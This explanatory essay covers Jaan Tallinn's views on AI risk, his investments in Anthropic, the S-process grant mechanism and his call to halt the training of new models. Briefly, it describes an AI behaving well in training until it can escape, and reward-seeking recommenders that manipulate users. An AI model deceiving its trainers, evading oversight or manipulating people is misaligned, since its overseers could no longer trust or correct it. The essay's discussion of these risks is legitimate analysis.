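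They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet basic needs. The first can turn into the second. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while people's incomes only double. They can buy twice as many manufactured goods at today's prices and may feel richer. But if the price of land rises with the size of the economy, their incomes will buy only a fifth as much land as before, and food will become more expensive too.

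*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People could also use their votes and bargaining power before they lose them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would spend their growing wealth on influencing both politics and public opinion. Tallinn was a little more hopeful, citing human cloning as something companies could have made money from but society mostly chose not to do.

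Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people and organisations will stay in control. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building applications and from adopting them, and expect large economic effects to take decades. In the meantime, they expect more and more human jobs to consist of controlling AI. On this view, the freight company's manager has an early version of such a job.

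The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies. She also rejects the idea that AI can be controlled without technical breakthroughs. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* raises a more awkward problem by describing an interview in which Narayanan foresaw chief executives deferring to AI oracles on most or all of a company's big decisions.

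Those executives would still formally be in charge. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires company directors to be human. But if an oracle chooses the options and ranks them, as Tallinn pointed out, it has already made part of the decision. Executives have real control only if they can tell when the advice is bad and can reject it without falling behind competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that every company will have people in charge of its AI, even if Tallinn is also right that competition leaves those people with little to do except approve the AI's recommendations.

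### Which management techniques carry over?

Tallinn liked the comparison because every leader has delegated something and seen it go wrong. He thought some of the techniques they learn from this might apply to AI. Critch and Krueger say people need to be able to understand an AI system, instruct it, and regain control when understanding and instruction fail. Managers need the same abilities with employees, but they use them differently.

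The comparison holds best for giving instructions. A clear brief, a spending limit and a small first task are sensible precautions whether the worker is a person or an AI. Software even has some advantages, because a company can test a model on thousands of invented cases, record everything it does and go back to an earlier version. But unlike a dishonest clerk, who harms one employer, a flawed popular model can affect thousands of companies on the same day, because every copy has the same flaw.

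The comparison is weaker when it comes to control. Employees behave partly because they could lose their wages, their reputation or their freedom. A model has none of these to lose, and nobody can sue it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Such rulings give companies a reason to supervise their models, but they don't deter the models themselves.

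Managers also understand employees by analogy with themselves. Tallinn thought this would fail with AI, which he called "more alien than Alien". A human imagined the monster in that film, and real aliens would probably be products of evolution. Eyes have evolved several times on Earth, so aliens from a similar planet might have them too. An AI is not a product of evolution, and does not even have to feed itself while it learns.

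Language models complicate this claim because they learn from text that humans wrote. In April 2023, Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, suggested to Tallinn that humanity was lucky to have got "soft", slow language models rather than something like DeepMind's AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself and made moves no human would have tried.

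Tallinn agreed that the slowness helped for now, but he had explained earlier why familiar behaviour might mislead. Training selects an AI for how it behaves, and many motives could produce the same behaviour. In the worst case, an AI would realise that it was in training and act as its trainers wished until it could escape. Employers also choose people by how they behave at an interview, but they can assume that a candidate shares most ordinary human needs and fears. Training on human text therefore makes an AI easier to instruct and talk to, but it is much weaker evidence of what the AI will do when nobody is checking.

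### Are humans a million times slower?

Tallinn told Perry that humans run "about one million to one billion times slower" than AI would. This is reasonable as a comparison of signal speeds. A nerve cell fires around 100 times a second, while a one-gigahertz computer chip completes a billion cycles a second, making it ten million times faster.

But cycle speed doesn't measure speed of thought, because billions of nerve cells work at the same time, and a large language model needs hundreds of billions of calculations to produce one token, about three-quarters of an English word. In 2025 commercial models commonly wrote around 100 tokens, or 75 words, a second. A person speaks at about 2.5 words a second, so the models were about 30 times faster. Special chips that produced 1,000 tokens a second made them about 300 times faster. The difference is smaller for models that reason at length before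 answering, and a medicine designed by AI still has to wait for a clinical trial.

Tallinn's later remarks show that the two kinds of speed can differ. In 2023 he told The Cognitive Revolution that the slowness of language models was "pure inefficiency", and cited the human brain as proof that a mind could work faster. The gap may well widen as engineers remove that inefficiency. His argument about firms does not depend on a factor of a million, since in the freight company a factor of 100 was enough for the manager's check to account for almost all of the delay.

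### What Tallinn would not delegate to

Tallinn preferred to delegate to systems that are not agents, meaning they do not pursue goals by acting in the world. He also liked systems with no model of human beings, such as an AI that makes predictions only about chemistry or microbiology. An AI without such a model cannot set out to deceive people, but someone can still misuse it. In 2022, researchers at an American drug-discovery company reported that their software had proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including known nerve agents, in under six hours after they set it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it.

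In 2023 he added that people should keep AI development for themselves. Once models are better at it than any human researcher, he said, the most capable systems on the planet could appear without humans helping or even being consulted. He distinguished handing AI development to AI from using one AI to constrain another, as Anthropic does when it trains a model with AI feedback based on written principles. Current practice goes against most of his advice. Language models learn a lot about people from their training text, companies sell them as agents, and AI laboratories use them to write code for the next generation.

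Tallinn was strictest about systems that manipulate people. He wanted very good arguments for having any, and said that selling more things was not good enough. His example was Facebook's recommender system, which chooses what each user sees and whose purpose, he thought, was at least implicitly to manipulate them. He also cited computer scientist Stuart Russell's point about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Such a system changes its environment to get more reward, and that environment includes any people it deals with. A recommender rewarded for clicks over several months could therefore gain by making its users more predictable. One that learns only to predict the next click has much less incentive to do so.

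Tallinn admitted that recommenders were a "noisy" early example of the alignment problem, and later evidence supports his caution. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms, which suggests the algorithm was good at holding their attention, but their political polarisation did not change significantly. The experiment could not rule out slower effects, or effects on society as a whole.

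Perry asked whether regulation was the answer, and Tallinn thought it very possibly was, especially in the EU. The EU's AI Act now bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if the techniques seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

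The Act's preamble says that lawful advertising does not in itself count as harmful manipulation. A feed that persuades someone to buy another pair of shoes would therefore probably be legal, although it would fail Tallinn's test. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to his wish for systems that do not model people. It requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling the user, but users have to choose it.

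## Can a worried investor steer AI companies, and why did Tallinn call for a halt?

Tallinn welcomed European regulation in 2021, but he thought he could do more good by talking to people inside AI companies. When Perry suggested on the podcast that campaigners might stigmatise harmful algorithms as they had stigmatised oil, Tallinn replied that "inside work" felt more productive for the time being. He wanted society to resist the temptation of quick commercial and military uses of AI, to give alignment researchers more time, though he admitted that he had no complete plan. By December 2026 he was asking governments to stop companies from training new models.

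### Friends in company kitchens

Tallinn joked that he invested in AI companies so he could hang around in their kitchens and talk about the dangers of AI, which he said he had actually done. He found that researchers were often more worried than their bosses. He hoped that, with the researchers' help, a coalition of companies might publicly choose scientific discovery over manipulating people for money.

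He also introduced engineers from different countries to one another, and thought it helped that he lived in Estonia, between Beijing and New York. Agreements between institutions seemed much harder to build, but he thought trust between individuals could spread upwards.

The Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957, are a precedent. Their discussions contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. But governments had to sign the treaty, and many of those scientists advised governments. An engineer who worries about AI may have no such access to government.

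On Manifold in 2026, Hsu said that leading researchers he had just met in China took the prospect of human-level AI less seriously than Californians did. He thought the Chinese government could restrain its companies fairly easily once its leaders believed the danger was real, and Tallinn agreed. If so, friendly contact with engineers would matter mainly as a way to reach those leaders. Tallinn's access in America was also limited, since he had not spoken to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for about two years.

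### Whose money builds the company?

People often asked Tallinn why he invested in AI if he was afraid of it. He thought someone else would fund the companies if he didn't, and that the people asking assumed otherwise. If he was right, refusing to invest would do little to stop a company, but investing could change who owned it.

Many startups raise money from venture capital firms, which have a legal duty to seek profit for the pension funds, endowments and other backers whose money they invest. Those backers may sue a firm that neglects this duty. Tallinn invested his own money, so he was free to lose it and could support founders who wanted to turn down a profitable military contract, for example. He also encouraged other investors with the same freedom to join him.

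Suppose a company can raise $100 million from venture capitalists without Tallinn. If he invests $20 million and they invest only $80 million, the company has the same budget but friendlier owners. If they invest $90 million instead, the company has an extra $10 million, and half of Tallinn's money has gone into faster AI development.

Even in the first case, the venture capitalists keep their $20 million and may invest it in a rival AI company. If AI money is easy to replace, as Tallinn assumes, his own investment looks less harmful, but displacing other investors is also less useful. The strategy therefore depends on whether friendlier owners change what a company does.

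### The Anthropic test

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Five weeks after the podcast came out, Anthropic (2021) announced its first major funding round, a $124 million round led by Tallinn. It also named Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, among the other investors, but no venture capital firm. Tallinn had told Perry that he sometimes made small investments as a "ticket" to talk to people, and sometimes bigger ones. Leading the round was a larger role than a "ticket" investment, because the lead investor usually negotiates the terms.

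Tallinn invested again in Anthropic's second round. The company said Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its bankruptcy administrators sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, the largest block to an Abu Dhabi investment company. Founders can choose their first investors, but they may have little say over who owns the shares later.

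In an online discussion in 2025, critics told Tallinn that investing in a company signals approval of it and makes it harder to speak out against it later. They also thought Anthropic might have struggled to start if people worried about AI had refused to support it, leaving one fewer competitor. Tallinn said the point about approval had given him pause at the time, and he had discussed it with Yudkowsky. But he was confident that the founders could have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps at a better price. He thought they had wanted to keep the profit motive out of their early strategy. It was not obvious to him that the world would have been better if he had declined to invest.

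Tallinn did call the criticism fair if one judges policies rather than single acts. One investor's refusal may change nothing, because another will step in. But many investors may be reasoning this way, and if they all refused, along with the researchers who share their worries, the company might never start. Tallinn accepted that sympathetic investors might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he was unsure. Venture capitalists could have replaced his money, but not the approval of someone known for worrying about AI.

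Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose proposal for digital money preceded Bitcoin, had declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. Dai did not want to signal approval of the company's plans and safety views, become biased in its favour, or take part in something that Dai thought would increase existential risk. Dai doubted that human decisions are linked closely enough for the argument about policies to apply, but these reasons do not depend on it. For example, a shareholder can become biased even if the company would have found the money elsewhere.

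Tallinn took some precautions against this. He told Manifold that he had turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because it would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute. By declining, he gave up his best formal means of influencing the company, but his shares still gave him a financial interest in its success. By 2026 he thought each stakeholder had less and less say as Anthropic grew. Events there also moved too fast for him to follow from abroad. He said he could not make a company do something it did not want to do.

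That spring Anthropic held back the general release of Mythos, its most capable model at the time. Tallinn said he had not been directly involved. He called the delay a serious counterexample to the view that AI companies will not regulate themselves, and hoped it would ease the pressure on others. But in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. A company can also continue development while delaying a release, and even use the unreleased model to help build the next one. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but weak evidence that it would stop training while its rivals continued.

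Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, but this did little to increase outside investors' influence. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the directors. If Tallinn held 2% of the ordinary voting shares, he would have about 1% of the general vote.

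The listing matters more for his philanthropy. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that he gives more when he is richer, and that safety work needs his money most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares are likely to do well. But the policy works only if he can sell in time. He admitted in 2025 that he was short of money he could readily spend, and that it would work badly if dangerous AI arrived very soon.

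He now has a public market to sell in, but not every share can be resold immediately. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that Anthropic set earliest dates for reselling restricted shares. Hsu had asked an AI to estimate Tallinn's stake and got a figure of about $10 billion, though he warned that this could be totally wrong.

### How the S-process divides grants

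Tallinn gives away some of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses software called the S-process to divide it. Recommenders study the applicants and estimate how much good each additional sum would do. They debate and may revise their ratings, but they do not have to agree. The funders then read the debates and rate the recommenders in the same way.

The software hands out the money in simulated steps of $1,000. At each step, it finds the recommender the funder would most like to have allocate the next $1,000, then the applicant that recommender would most like to give it to.

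In an invented example, a funder values successive grants through recommender A at 10, 7 and 4, and through recommender B at 8, 5 and 2. Recommender A values the first $1,000 for applicant X at 9 and the second at 5, and for applicant Y at 7 and 3. Recommender B values them at 10 and 4 for Y, and at 6 and 2 for applicant Z.

| Step | Funder's next values | Chosen recommender's next values | Recipient of $1,000 |
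|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 10, B 8 | A: X 9, Y 7 | X |
| 2 | A 7, B 8 | B: Y 10, Z 6 | Y |
| 3 | A 7, B 5 | A: X 5, Y 3 | X |
| 4 | A 4, B 5 | B: Y 4, Z 6 | Z |

X receives $2,000, and Y and Z receive $1,000 each. A would have given the third grant to Y if Y still had nothing, but B had already funded Y. The process therefore keeps two recommenders from both paying for Y's most urgent needs, even though they never agreed on a joint list.

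Recommenders do not know how much money there will be. Tallinn said this means they have to be honest, but it only makes lying risky and does not remove the temptation. Suppose B guesses that A will fund Y, and falsely lowers Y's values to 5 and 1. The second grant then goes to Z, the third to Y through A, and the fourth to Z again. Y still gets its $1,000 and Z gets twice as much as before, so B prefers this result. But if the funder had only $2,000, the money would run out before Y received anything, and B would lose the grant that B valued most. Funders can also rate a recommender lower if the recommender's numbers do not fit the arguments.

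The fund's grants grew from about $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and Tallinn said that roughly half of his giving did not appear on its list. Spending on AI itself is far larger. He told Manifold that the world was spending roughly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, including energy, and almost certainly less than $1 billion on safety.

More money would not necessarily solve the problem, because much technical safety research had, according to Tallinn, also helped to make AI more capable. One example is training models on human ratings of their answers. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make models follow human wishes, and it also made chatbots much easier to sell. Tallinn said it was easier to be sure that a grant would have an effect than that the effect would be good.

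### From a six-month pause to a moratorium

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tallinn later told Manifold that the purpose was to give society time to react. The organisers had debated whether to set a period, and chose six months partly to show that no pause was possible without government intervention. No laboratory agreed to pause, which supports his point. Even a six-month pause would hardly have been enough to solve alignment.

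Tallinn also listed his policy priorities on his website: liability and labelling laws, veto committees, certification for data centres, speed limits for AI, and a global off-switch. In 2025, one of his critics liked the liability proposal but thought industry lobbying had made it hard to pass. The critic thought labels would inform the public without putting much pressure on companies, and that companies would influence, restructure or ignore a veto committee, as they had other supposedly independent bodies. The critic also thought the more technical proposals might help AI companies, which could go along with complicated procedures and then undermine them. The critic preferred to work with residents and environmental groups that already opposed large data centres. Tallinn thanked the critic, said the page was over a year old and badly needed an update, and passed the comments on to the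 people revising it.

In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. Those conditions might take decades to meet, whereas the 2023 letter had called for a time-limited pause.

Tallinn explained on Manifold why he had changed his approach. He had begun by supporting a few small groups and raising awareness among academics, and had then tried to influence legislators. That effort had made little progress with the current American administration, so he was turning towards "popular demand" for rules, which would make it easier for politicians to act. He said most people in the West told pollsters they disliked AI when asked about it, but did not mention it when asked what was going badly. He also wanted most of the world's governments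 to realise that the United States, China and a few companies were deciding their future. If those governments became as alarmed as Denmark was when the United States threatened to annex Greenland, he thought the situation would change quickly.

Some people in AI safety would rather campaign on issues such as jobs, which the public finds easier to understand. Tallinn thought people should address those problems too, but say what actually worries them. The message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that this makes his task harder. But a campaign about jobs could win retraining and benefits without slowing AI development.

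In an interview that the BBC reported on 5 December 2026, Tallinn called on governments to temporarily halt the training of new models. People could keep using existing models while governments and researchers developed better safeguards, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within years* (2026). His reason was that AI increasingly helps to build more advanced AI, which could outpace human oversight. "That process needs to stop," he said. Dina reports that he saw the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a step in the right direction.

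### What would a halt have to cover?

A ban on training new models has to define what counts as a new model. Developers usually train a model first to predict text and then use reinforcement learning to teach it skills such as programming. If the ban covered only the first stage, developers could keep improving existing models through the second.

Two leading companies were arguing about a similar problem that week. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed industry-wide limits based partly on a model's loss, a measure of how well it predicts text (lower is better). Dina reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, saw merit in this measure but thought a limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and its reasoning model o3 about 0.902, though o3 was much better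 at mathematics. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

Tallinn's halt could avoid this problem if it covered both stages, but it would then also stop some safety research, since researchers often train models to test their methods. Governments could exempt small models, although better algorithms would keep making those more capable. Chip factories would also keep running, so if the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, the first training run after a two-year halt could use four times as much computing power as the last one before it. A halt would therefore help most if researchers made progress on alignment in the meantime, or if governments kept some limits afterwards.

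The halt would also have to be international, since few countries would stop alone. Tallinn told Manifold that Chinese officials had at least said they were open to coordination, though he did not know their motives.

Dina records two objections that the BBC mentioned. Some people dismiss the industry's calls for rules as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead. This is a serious objection to Tallinn's version of a halt, because companies with the best models could keep selling them while challengers could not train anything better. Anthropic and Tallinn might both benefit. But leading companies would also lose the chance to build the better models their investors are paying for, and Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss alone suggest that Anthropic does not welcome every restriction.

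Other critics see stark predictions about AI as advertising for it. Tallinn gave this suspicion some support when he told Manifold that company leaders who admit the risk gain legitimacy with their staff, which helps them recruit talented people. He still thought many of them sincerely believed the risk was real. Tallinn himself was alarmed before he owned shares in DeepMind or Anthropic, so he did not invent his concern to promote them, though his forecast could still be wrong.

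He favoured public demonstrations of what AI can do because they let people judge the technology for themselves. For this reason, he thought OpenClaw, a program that lets language models carry out tasks on a user's computer, had probably done more good than harm. He said most of its dangers would exist without it, but people would not be able to see them.
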